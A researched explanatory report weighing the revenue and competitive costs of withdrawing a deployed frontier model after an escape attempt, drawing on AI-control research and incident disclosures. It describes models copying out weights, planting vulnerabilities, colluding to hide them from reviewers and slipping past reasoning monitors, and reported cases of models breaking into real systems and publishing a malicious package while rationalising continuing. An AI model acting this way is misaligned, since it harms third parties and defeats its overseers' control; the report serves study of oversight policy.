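# The commercial and competitive costs of withdrawing a deployed frontier AI model

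## What it means to withdraw a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A few companies train such models and sell access to them. Withdrawing a model means ending customers' access to it, temporarily or permanently. Developers routinely withdraw older models when newer ones replace them. The decision is much harder when a developer has evidence that a model now serving paying customers made an escape attempt, meaning that it acted to run, copy itself or gain access outside the limits its developer set. The developer could then stop selling the model, block some of what it can do, take it away from its own staff, or stop training the next one, though only some of these steps cost money immediately.

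OpenAI and Anthropic are the two companies most relevant to this question. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was valued at $852 billion in March 2026 (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). It has delayed its IPO until the first half of 2027, and it cut the valuation it is seeking to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

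Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI researchers who doubted that OpenAI was on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On 19 November 2026 it became the first big frontier developer to go public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

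### Who can switch it off

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, then its newest model, three days after release. It did so because of new US export controls, not an escape attempt. The controls barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. They took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was off sale for 19 days.

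A developer can replace a model most easily in its own apps. Anthropic runs both the Claude.ai chatbot and the model behind it, so it can swap one model for another without the customer doing anything. In June, new sessions opened on the customer's default model or on Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, and sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian report. Anthropic also lets the owners of business accounts choose which models their staff can use, and on its Enterprise plans a later model, Fable 5.2, stayed off for its first week unless an administrator enabled it. A fault found within days of such a launch would affect fewer large companies.

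Software firms mostly use models through the developer's programming interface, or API. A customer's program sends a request that names a particular model, and the developer's servers send back an answer. If that model is withdrawn, no other model automatically replaces it. After the June withdrawal, requests naming Fable 5 failed, and Anthropic advised customers who had built it into their products to move to another model. The same decision can therefore leave one customer with a slightly worse chatbot and another with a broken product. Requests also fail once an ordinary retirement takes effect, but Anthropic promises on its *Model deprecations* page to give a retirement date and recommend a replacement beforehand. The June order, by contrast, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon.

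A developer may need a cloud reseller's help to withdraw a model, because the developer does not always run the model the reseller sells. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their cloud customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers it through two services. One is the Claude Platform on AWS, where Amazon handles the login and the bill while Anthropic runs the service. The other is Amazon Bedrock, where AWS says it operates the inference stack, meaning the machines and software that produce the answers. In *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic recommends Bedrock to companies that need Amazon alone to process their data. Anthropic can cut off a model on the Claude Platform by itself, but it presumably needs AWS to act on Bedrock.

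Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for the versions of Claude that they run. For one OpenAI model on Bedrock, GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS instead follows OpenAI's notice periods, with exceptions for safety or compliance. These rules mostly cover planned retirements, and an emergency withdrawal might well be faster. However, some evidence suggests that changes reach the cloud services later than Anthropic's own channels. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to its own apps and API first and promised the cloud services access "as quickly as possible". When it updated Fable's safety filters on 6 August, it again began with its own channels and listed the clouds as still to follow, including the Claude Platform on AWS, which it operates. Both cases involved restoring or updating a model, so they are only indirect evidence of how fast a reseller would switch one off.

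Some users reach models through intermediaries beyond the resellers. Vercel, whose gateway gives programmers access to many developers' models, told users in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when access would return. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for indirect integrations that could still call the suspended models, and to check whether any of their vendors might keep routing requests to them. Vercel could cite a government directive as its reason for cutting access, but a developer acting on its own evidence would have to rely on its contracts and its partners' cooperation.

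In a few cases, the developer may be unable to shut a model off. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no "kill switch" for its models once the Pentagon has deployed them and cannot see what they do there, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, but a specific claim made to a court carries some weight. The extreme case is an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Its maker can stop offering the download but cannot withdraw the copies people already have.

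### Halts that cost revenue now, and halts that do not

"Halt" is a loose word. News reports use it, or "pause", for decisions with very different commercial effects.

| Kind of halt | What stops | Effect on current revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal without a fallback | All customer access to the model | Spending on that model stops |
| Rollback | Access to the newer model; customers move to an earlier one, the fallback model | Part of the spending survives on the fallback |
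| Restricted features | Certain requests or tools, while the model stays on sale | Small, unless customers were paying mainly for those features |
| Training pause | The training of new models | None at first |
| Shelved release | The launch of a model customers do not yet have | None at first; the developer gives up expected sales |
| End of internal use | Work by the developer's staff with the model | None at first; research slows |

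Pausing training or shelving a release doesn't change the service that existing customers pay for. The developer may lose ground to rivals and miss out on expected sales, but it doesn't immediately lose existing revenue. Either decision is therefore weak evidence of what the same company would do with a model that already brings in money.

A rollback is a compromise that works only if the fallback model is free of the fault, which is not guaranteed. In the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic warned that models built with the help of earlier models could replicate their flaws, and that such flaws would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. If the newest model inherited the fault from its predecessor, a rollback would move customers to the model it came from. The developer would have to test the fallback before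 relying on it, and in the meantime would have to either suspend service or offer a model that might have the same fault.

Fable 5 returned with restricted features. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks users' requests and the model's outputs, to catch the technique that had alarmed the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging work more often. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead.

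That filter deals with misuse by customers. After an escape attempt, the worry would be the model's own actions, so a comparable restriction would presumably limit its ability to run code, reach the internet, or work unsupervised for hours. Khaleej Times attributes Anthropic's growth particularly to Claude Code, a coding agent that customers buy because it acts on their computers with limited supervision. An effective restriction could therefore cost nearly as much as a rollback.

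### What counts as an escape attempt

The definition of "escape" given at the start concerns what a model did. Whether the model in any sense wanted to get out is a separate question, and a developer may have to act before anyone can answer it. *Catching AIs red-handed*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, uses "escaping" more broadly, to cover a model copying out its weights, hacking the datacenter, or causing some other bad outcome that is difficult to reverse.

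The clearest case is a model trying to copy itself. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Almost no customer's task requires a model to send its own weights to an outside machine, so a log of the attempt would be hard to dismiss. Whether the attempt succeeded matters a great deal, because ending sales would do nothing about a copy that had already been made.

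Unauthorised access to other systems is more open to argument. Anthropic's prospectus lists, among the company's risks, models that gain access to third parties' systems against the user's original intent. But a model told to finish a job may break through a barrier simply because it is in the way. From the same log, one engineer will call this an escape attempt and another will call it an overeager agent with badly set permissions. The remedies differ too, since correcting a permission takes an afternoon and retraining a model may take months.

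The same conduct can also occur in a staged test, where researchers deliberately leave the model a way out and watch what it does. Nobody outside the test gets hurt, and the researchers can repeat it with one detail changed. But sceptics can object that the model recognised the set-up, or that the scenario all but told it to leave.

Redwood considers a model "caught" only when its actions are strong direct evidence that it is intentionally subverting its safety measures. In Redwood's example, a copy of the model working as a programmer inside the AI company slips a subtle vulnerability into security-critical software. A second copy, assigned to review the code, carefully avoids writing the test that would expose it. Another then uses the vulnerability to try to gain full control of a computer in the datacenter. Each of the early steps could pass for ordinary bad programming on its own. The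 evidence of intent comes from the whole pattern, and a real developer might find only part of it.

Commercial pressure is harder to resist when the evidence is partial in this way, because the developer then has a reasonable case for keeping the model deployed. The dispute over Fable 5 gives some idea of that case, although it was about misuse. The government thought the evidence justified cutting off the model. Anthropic ran the same technique on weaker models and found that every one it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to recalling "a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by frontier developers. Anthropic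 may well have been right about the facts, but a developer could reuse the argument almost word for word after its model failed a staged escape test that its rivals' models also failed.

### Withdrawn from sale, still at work

A model is deployed if outside customers can use it, and internally deployed if only the developer's staff can. Withdrawal can move a model from deployed to internally deployed overnight without reducing how much it is used. Every step in Redwood's example takes place on the developer's own computers, and ending sales does not affect the copies there, so withdrawing a model does not necessarily make it safe.

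According to its prospectus, Anthropic relies on its own models to produce future ones. Taking a suspect model away from researchers would therefore slow the next product, while taking it away from customers would cut current sales. A developer might accept one of these losses and refuse the other. It could end sales and announce a withdrawal in good faith, yet still use the model to write code close to its own weights. It could also keep selling a model that it no longer trusted on its own network. The June order was unusual because it applied inside the company, covering foreign nationals among Anthropic's employees. A developer that withdraws a model voluntarily has to decide for itself how much of its internal use to end.

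### The sources of pressure

Four pressures discourage a developer from withdrawing a model. Withdrawal costs revenue. It disrupts customers, some of whom will have built products on the model and will want contracts that penalise the developer for an outage. It may alarm investors, whose money pays for computing capacity the developer has yet to use. And rivals, including less careful ones, can sell to the customers the developer turns away. Redwood expects many of the company's stakeholders to be "deeply opposed" to a shutdown, so it wants developers to commit to a procedure beforehand.

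These pressures can come from the same companies. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth roughly $74 billion on paper in April, when Anthropic's valuation was about a quarter of what it is now, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon also sells Claude through Bedrock, and Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. Amazon's researchers also found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the government's order. Google agreed to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public sale, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). It also resells Claude and builds frontier models that compete with it.

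## Four views of what a developer would or should do

Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, expects AI developers to go on using a model even after they catch it trying to escape. He also thinks they should stop. Those opinions are compatible, because one is about what companies will do under pressure and the other is about what they ought to do. Arguments about withdrawal tend to mix the two, so each of the views below carries a label. Four views cover most of the ground:

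1. The developer would keep the model running, or stop it only briefly. (A prediction.)
2. Developers should promise in advance to withdraw any model they catch. (A recommendation.)
3. Withdrawing alone does more harm than good, because less careful developers gain. (A prediction about rivals, with a recommendation drawn from it.)
4. The behaviour is a fault that the developer can repair while the model stays in service. (A diagnosis, with a recommendation drawn from it.)

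Shlegeris and his colleagues use "deploy" broadly, to include a company's own use of its model. He mostly pictures the model working inside the company, with perhaps 100,000 copies running alongside 1,000 human researchers, and says little about customers. Some of his reasons for continuing to deploy a model are therefore reasons to keep using it for research, and they bear on sales only indirectly.

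### The model keeps running

Shlegeris explained his prediction in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit that runs a podcast. His argument starts before anyone has caught a model scheming (secretly working to subvert its developer's safety measures). He doubts that a developer could get the probability that a very capable model is scheming below 5%. He thinks a company facing such odds might well deploy the model, although people have tended to assume it would not. Competitors may be more careless and have no plans to slow down, international coordination may have proved difficult, or other AIs may already have escaped. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that people might be expecting a long pause at that point, Shlegeris called such a pause "extremely implausible".

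Shlegeris thinks that if a company caught its model scheming, this would change minds less than an outsider might expect. Someone who already put the chance of scheming at 30% would move to 100%, which is only about a threefold increase. Someone who had put it at one in a thousand would have to revise their view much more, but he expects people who were very sceptical to stay fairly sceptical, because there will be enough doubt about the incident to let them. He imagines them saying "AIs do weird stuff sometimes." Wiblin offered two more excuses, that pausing would be too risky and that the people involved were just incompetent.

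Competitors would also have an excuse to keep going. Shlegeris says that if he ran a company that wanted to race ahead, and a rival told him that its AI had tried to escape, he would at least claim that the rival might have rigged the training to produce the attempt. He says rigging it would be very easy, and proving that nobody had done so would be basically impossible. Wiblin suggested that a rival might do it so that the government would crack down on everyone, giving the rival time to catch up. Shlegeris suggested that "some crazy doomer" on the rival's staff might instead have acted alone. The developer that caught the attempt therefore can't count on its evidence to slow its careless competitors, and stopping alone looks as dangerous as it did before.

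Shlegeris is more guarded in writing. In Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option*, he predicts only that companies "won't necessarily stop deploying" such models, and he says that a company that kept deploying for bad reasons would plausibly still move far more of its resources to the problem. He also describes a brief stop in which the developer catches the model, looks for the cause without a particularly principled method, trains a new model with a fix, and deploys that one. He thinks a reasonable observer might then put the chance that the new model is scheming at about 60%. Customers would have seen an outage followed by an upgrade, so a company with a product to sell would probably find this outcome most attractive.

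The excuses are believable, but it's less clear that the decision-makers could use them. Shlegeris says in the same interview that once the whole safety team is examining a real catch, its members will easily see that it couldn't have been an accident. His prediction therefore requires executives to dismiss something their own specialists find obvious. Executives do sometimes overrule specialists, but in that case the real cause is money or fear of rivals, and doubts about the evidence are a pretext.

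The threefold figure has a similar weakness, because it describes somebody who was already at 30%. An executive who sells the model to millions of people presumably started lower, so believing the evidence would be a large shock and might well lead to a shutdown. The prediction therefore depends on how easily executives can disbelieve the evidence and on how much the company loses if they believe it. Shlegeris argued from incentives, and the incidents of 2026 now allow a partial test.

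### A promise to shut down

The best-known proposal for withdrawing the model, the catch-then-shut-down plan, also comes from Redwood Research. Under this plan, a developer that catches its model trying to escape stops using that model. Redwood thought it plausible that developers would adopt such a policy, and it concedes that the plan may look like "an absurdly weak lab ask". It still wants developers to make the promise in advance, partly to withstand the opposition it expects and partly because a developer may need to act quickly, which is easier with preparation.

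As one preparation, Redwood suggests that developers write into their service agreements a right to disable a model, temporarily or permanently, if they find evidence of an escape attempt. Timing matters because a customer who might accept that clause under normal conditions would fight it during an outage.

Why would a developer deploy a model if it takes scheming seriously enough to prepare for it? Redwood's main answer is that the developer may start out thinking scheming is unlikely. Suppose it begins with a 25% estimate, which Redwood takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and later evidence lowers this to 10%. It could then be reasonable to invest heavily in ensuring it catches the model before it escapes, and much less in working out how to use it safely afterwards. The plan can also serve as a compromise between people who disagree about the danger. Those who think the model is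 safe get to launch it and don't expect to have to shut it down, while those who are worried get a guarantee, which they expect to need, that it will be shut down if caught. Redwood adds that a clear catch might make governments more willing to act, and that the developer could study the model after shutting it down.

The authors acknowledge that a shutdown might be unacceptable to a developer facing what they call inaction risk, the harm that could follow from not using the model. They also say the developer must be extremely confident that it has caught the model scheming, partly because a promise that false alarms could trigger would be too expensive to make. Even a plainly deliberate and harmful action wouldn't prove scheming, since the model might have had some less worrying reason for it.

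Reaching that level of confidence would probably take a huge investigation. Redwood notes in parentheses that the developer can carry it out while temporarily shut down. Much of the commercial difficulty comes from that shutdown, because the developer would give up sales during an investigation that might clear the model. If it kept selling the model while it investigated, the promise would have no effect until the investigation ended.

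Shlegeris has since become more pessimistic about both companies and governments. In the later essay, he says it seems "kind of unlikely" that a developer would simply stop using a model once confident that the model was scheming. When Redwood began this research in mid-2023, he recalls, there seemed to be some appetite for regulation, and companies were half-seriously discussing outside review of their safety arguments.

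His recommendation has nevertheless become stricter. According to Redwood Research, a reasonable company that first finds evidence that a production model is scheming should, at a bare minimum, disclose it publicly and halt virtually all use of every model that is about as capable or more so. It should bring such a model back, even for its own staff, only if an independent group with expertise in AI safety believes that doing so is the company's best way to reduce risk. This applies even if the company thinks it has found and fixed the cause. The company should publish its reasons and the names of the group's members before bringing any model back.

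This proposal would cost far more than withdrawing a single model. A rollback would satisfy it only if the fallback model were clearly less capable. After an escape attempt, a great deal of money would depend on whether a fallback like Opus 4.8 counted as "similar" to the withdrawn model. In judging whether to bring a model back, the outside group would consider only whether deployment reduced risk, so a company could not argue that it needed the income, except perhaps by showing that the income paid for safety work. Shlegeris guesses that companies that deploy known schemers won't behave this responsibly.

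The weakness of the original promise is that the developer has to be almost certain before it acts, so the promise is easy to make and may never apply. A pledge with two thresholds would be harder to evade. The developer would suspend the model on serious but incomplete evidence, and withdraw it permanently only after an investigation. Redwood's contract clause would already permit both. But the lower threshold would produce false alarms, and each one would cost sales. Redwood required near-certainty to avoid those losses.

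### Careless rivals

Shlegeris uses competition mostly to explain why a company might carry on. It can also serve as a reason why the company should. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. At least one developer of comparable models is less careful than the developer that made the catch.
2. If the careful developer withdraws its model alone, customers and money move to its rivals, including the less careful one.
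3. The less careful rival will not stop in response, whatever evidence it sees.
4. The careful developer can use its model and its income to reduce the danger from everyone's AI, and would lose much of that ability by withdrawing.
5. The danger of leaving the model in service is smaller than the danger that withdrawing it would add.

On this view, withdrawing alone makes the world less safe, and the developer should keep the model in service until other developers agree to stop too.

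Shlegeris accepts that something like this could be true. He thinks even a responsible developer might use a model it knows to be scheming if the model would drastically reduce the risk from other AIs, though only in "truly desperate circumstances". Anthropic has a related but milder position. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of pacing. Within one company, pacing means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. Across the field, it means a process that stops developers from lowering each other's standards, which must be verifiable and requires industry and government to coordinate. Anthropic listed steps it had already taken by itself and called for coordinated pacing as soon as possible. A company could agree with all of this and still withdraw a dangerous model on its own.

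The fourth premise supports continued sales less than it appears to. If the model is valuable because it can do safety research, the developer can stop selling it and keep using it for that research, with safeguards. Shlegeris defines "stop deploying" as going back to a small set of users who know that the model can't be trusted, and he doesn't think a developer should switch it off completely. The remaining reason to keep selling is income, which pays for safety research but also for the next, more capable model. The argument works only if the first effect outweighs the second.

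Another problem is that any developer can use the argument. Each company judges for itself whether it is the careful one, and most would presumably say they are. If every company reasoned this way, none would withdraw a model, however bad the evidence, and each would cite the others as its reason. The premises may still be true in a given case, but outsiders should give little weight to a company's own claim that it is more careful than its rivals.

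The third premise depends on how hard it is to get developers to stop together. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* makes a useful comparison. Many people regard slowing AI down as hopelessly difficult and yet are enthusiastic about trying to build a safe version of an extremely dangerous machine before anyone else builds an unsafe one. AI Impacts finds it far from obvious that slowing down is much the harder task. Some developers have at least said that they would be willing. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown this autumn, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

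Supporting a general slowdown commits a company to very little, though, and is different from agreeing to stop when a rival catches its own model trying to escape. A developer that has just logged an escape attempt has hours or days to decide. It can't negotiate an agreement in that time, so coordination would help only if the companies had already settled what each would do. They would also need a way to address suspicions that the incident was rigged, perhaps by letting an outside body inspect the model's training as well as the incident.

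The argument is strongest when the withdrawal is long. A developer could lose its position, staff and influence over how others behave in a year, but in a week it would lose only some sales and goodwill, and a careless rival would have little time to turn its new customers into a lasting lead. Anthropic's 19 days without Fable 5 did not prevent its record share sale, although customers could blame the government for that outage, so it is only a rough guide. But anyone who uses the fifth premise against a short withdrawal has to explain how a brief absence could add so much danger.

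### Repairing it in service

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Its explanation, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), is the best available example of the view that such behaviour is a fault to repair. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises. They had been instructed to break into a target, and they treated what they found online as part of the exercise.

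Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test. It reasoned that the models went through an open path and did not have to break out of anything, that none of them copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and that it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. It also noted that the newest of the three models stopped after identifying its target as real. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on the versions it sells, which the company said would have blocked the behaviour.

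If all of this is right, withdrawal would be the wrong remedy, because it would take a working product away from customers over a mistake in a test environment they never use. The developer would do better to close the open connection, write clearer instructions, monitor the tests, and leave the product as it is. Anthropic did not have to argue against withdrawal, because the question hardly arose given its diagnosis.

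By 31 August Anthropic had changed its diagnosis to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September, after a fuller investigation, it said it should not have relied on the models' own statements to make such strong claims about what they believed. It concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence in ways that let them continue, and had pursued a narrow task recklessly.

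The most worrying case was Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package on a public site. Investigators re-ran the model from points in the original record and edited what it saw to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions did not change meaningfully. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A mistaken belief that it was in a simulation can't be the whole explanation, because weakening that belief should have changed what it did.

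A repair also requires knowing the cause, and Anthropic found no single cause. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about both figures because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Still, if the next generation misbehaves 30% of the time, the developer has reduced the fault but not yet fixed it.

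The remaining argument for keeping those models on sale is that safeguards can contain the behaviour. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters, which check for hacking, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the checks in its coding agent's automatic mode would have blocked two of them. It also thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack anything. This is a fair case, but it differs from the one made in July because it depends on the safeguards holding while the underlying model remains flawed. One kind of monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning.

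Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that there can be a case for keeping a model in service even if it is scheming. He told 80,000 Hours that a developer that catches an escape attempt and keeps the model running might feel safer than it did before the attempt, because it has learned that the attempt failed and can use the example to catch the next one.

Redwood Research gives an example with illustrative numbers. Suppose that before a developer catches its model scheming, there is a 25% chance that the model is scheming and a 10% chance that it escapes if it is. The overall risk of escape is 0.25 × 0.10, or 2.5%. After the catch, scheming is certain, but if the developer's improved defences cut the chance of escape to 2%, the overall risk is also 2%, a fifth lower than before.

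The result depends on how much the developer improves after each catch. In another of Redwood's examples, a developer catches 99% of attempts and the other 1% succeed. If the developer learns nothing from its catches and the model makes 100 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the chance of success instead halves after every catch, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2%.

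If a developer assumed a probability *p* of scheming before it caught the model scheming, it must then cut the chance of a successful escape by a factor of at least 1/*p* to keep the total risk from rising. A developer that had assumed 25% needs a fourfold reduction, one that had assumed 5% needs a twentyfold reduction, and one that had assumed 0.1% needs a thousandfold reduction. The executives who were most confident that their model was safe therefore have the weakest grounds for saying that catching it has made them safer. Shlegeris expects these same executives to be the most reluctant to stop.

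The developer would also be making these estimates itself, at a time when it badly wanted them to be low. Redwood warns that a scheming model might stage clumsy attempts to give its developer a false sense of security. It also says that a developer might look closely at an attempt and realise that it had come far too close to succeeding. At a minimum, Redwood recommends a halt even when the company believes it has fixed the cause, and so directly rejects repairing the model in service as a first response.

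### How doubtful evidence keeps a model on sale

The July incidents were not a clear catch by Redwood's standard. Even in September, Anthropic had found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so a promise to shut down a model once it was caught would probably not have applied. But the incidents do show how long it can take to work out what a model did. Anthropic's interpretation changed substantially in about two months and became less reassuring.

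Doubt of this kind favours keeping a model on sale, even if everyone involved is honest. The cost of withdrawal is certain and immediate, while the benefit depends on the alarming interpretation being correct. Suppose, for illustration, that withdrawal would cost a developer $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the escape attempt were genuine. Withdrawal is then worthwhile only if the chance that the attempt was genuine is above 20%. An engineer who can plausibly blame a badly configured test may lower the estimate below 20% without disputing anything in the log.

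A developer that counts only its own losses has more reason to keep selling the model, because most of the harm from an escape would fall on other people. If it expected to bear only a tenth of the $10 billion in harm, an escape would cost it $1 billion and withdrawing the model would cost it $2 billion, so it would keep selling even if it were certain of an escape. Lawsuits, regulation and damage to its reputation would raise its share, perhaps by a lot. But these are more likely to follow a disaster than a near miss, and the developer has to decide at the near-miss stage.

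Delay also helps the developer if the model stays available during the investigation, because a longer inquiry loses it no sales and there is always another test worth running. If the model is withdrawn, the developer loses sales every week and has a reason to finish quickly. A rule about whether the model stays available by default during an investigation may therefore matter more than a rule about what to do once the facts are known.

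Anthropic can halt work before investigating a problem fully when little revenue is involved. It began reviewing its test records on 23 July and halted all its cyber evaluations the same day, after finding that models might have reached the internet. It confirmed the three incidents the next day. The pauses it later described also applied to testing and training. Nothing suggests that the company slanted its July account to protect sales. It published its own correction and gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate. It said its first analysis was limited because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The resulting explanation, though honest, happened to leave its products unaffected, and the company needed weeks to find out that it was too generous.

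The generous account of the incidents can also persist after it has been corrected. According to The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic's prospectus, filed in late October, attributes the incidents to a misconfigured testing environment and notes that the investigation found no evidence of models deliberately evading oversight. Both statements are consistent with the September findings, but an investor who read only a summary like that would come away with something close to the July view.

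### Where the views divide

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a company may impose on other people, but much of it is about five factual questions.

- How much revenue is at stake? About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, The Indian Express reports. The company has also promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments of about $269 billion in total, and it owes most of this whether or not it uses the computing capacity. If most spending would survive on a fallback model, the prediction that developers will carry on loses much of its force.
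- What would customers put up with? The promise to shut down is far easier to keep if contracts already let a developer suspend a model, and if customers can switch to another one without breaking their own products.
- What would investors put up with? Anthropic's seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes, so public shareholders can't outvote them. They still depend on other people's money, and investors can refuse to supply more of it without winning a vote.
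- What would rivals do? The argument against withdrawing alone requires that customers leave quickly, that they go to less careful developers, and that those developers ignore the warning. Any of these could be false. Anthropic itself acknowledges in the prospectus that stronger safeguards can delay new models and may harm its competitive position.
- What have developers done so far? Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. That is a real sacrifice, but customers did not yet have the model. The better test of all four views is whether any developer has taken a model away from paying customers because of what the model itself did.

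## How much revenue a withdrawal would cost

Anthropic earned $16.96 billion in revenue in the three months to the end of September 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the previous three months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At the September quarter's rate, the company would have lost roughly $1.3 billion a week if it had stopped selling everything. A withdrawal would probably cost a good deal less, because most withdrawals would leave some models on sale and some customers would switch to them.

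Most of the calculations below use Anthropic's figures, because it is selling shares to the public and so has to publish accounts. OpenAI is still private, and its revenue is known mainly from conflicting leaks.

### What the accounts show

Usage-based payments made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which mainly affects how quickly a withdrawal would reduce revenue. Customers who pay by use would stop paying for a model the day it was withdrawn. Subscribers have usually paid for the month already, and they may not cancel over a week's disruption. Subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, compared with about $3.8 billion from usage, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

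Contracts would do little to slow the fall in revenue. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Anthropic's revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual".

How much revenue a withdrawal would cost depends on how much comes from the withdrawn model. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue "last quarter" came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, an account of the October prospectus. It isn't clear whether that means the second quarter or the third. The figure is close to the usage-based share of revenue but measures something different, since both subscribers and customers who pay by use can be on new or old models.

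The five largest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, and none exceeded 10%, according to Financial Express (2026). Their combined share fell from 36% in the first quarter to about 21% in the third, according to figures in The Indian Express, even though each of them was spending more than ever. More than 11,900 business customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they accounted for $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, according to Sacra (2026). About 40 million smaller customers made up the rest.

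### A formula for the loss

The cost of a withdrawal can be written as:

weekly loss = *R* × *s* × (1 − *k*), plus lasting losses from customers who leave

Here *R* is the developer's weekly revenue, *s* is the share of it that comes from the withdrawn models, and *k* is the fraction of that share the developer keeps by moving customers to a fallback model. *k* is 1 if every customer moves and spends as much as before, in which case the developer loses no revenue, and 0 if no customers move.

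If Anthropic withdrew every model less than six months old (*s* = 0.8) and kept half of the spending on them, it would lose 1.3 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about $0.5 billion a week, and $6.8 billion over 13 weeks. If all its revenue stopped, it would lose about $17 billion a quarter.

| What Anthropic withdraws | *s* | *k* | Loss per week | Loss over 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 0.114 | 0.5 | $0.07 billion | $1.0 billion |
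| Opus 4.8 alone | 0.28 | 0.5 | $0.18 billion | $2.4 billion |
| All models under six months old, most spending kept | 0.8 | 0.8 | $0.21 billion | $2.7 billion |
| The same models, half kept | 0.8 | 0.5 | $0.52 billion | $6.8 billion |
| The same models, little kept | 0.8 | 0.2 | $0.83 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Everything | 1 | 0 | $1.30 billion | $17.0 billion |

These inputs aren't equally reliable. *R* comes from the accounts. The 0.8 for newer models comes from a single press report on the prospectus, and the shares for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 come from a sample of American businesses. All the values of *k* are assumptions, since no developer has published how its customers' spending changed after they lost a model. Depending on *k*, the 13-week cost in the table for the same set of models ranges from $2.7 billion to $10.9 billion.

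*R* is also out of date. Anthropic's run rate, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a year, had reached $81 billion by the end of October, or nearly $1.6 billion a week. At that pace, the middle case would cost about $0.6 billion a week and $8.1 billion over 13 weeks.

Losing $6.8 billion in revenue would have increased Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss from $567 million to more than $7 billion if operating expenses had stayed the same. The National's *Anthropic reports $17bn in Q3 revenue before supersized IPO* (2026) puts those expenses at $17.52 billion. Because the company has grown so fast, losing 40% of its sales would still have left it with about $10.2 billion, which is 12% less than in the previous quarter and more than twice what it took in during the first quarter. Its costs have grown too, so the same revenue would now leave a much bigger shortfall.

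### What one model earns

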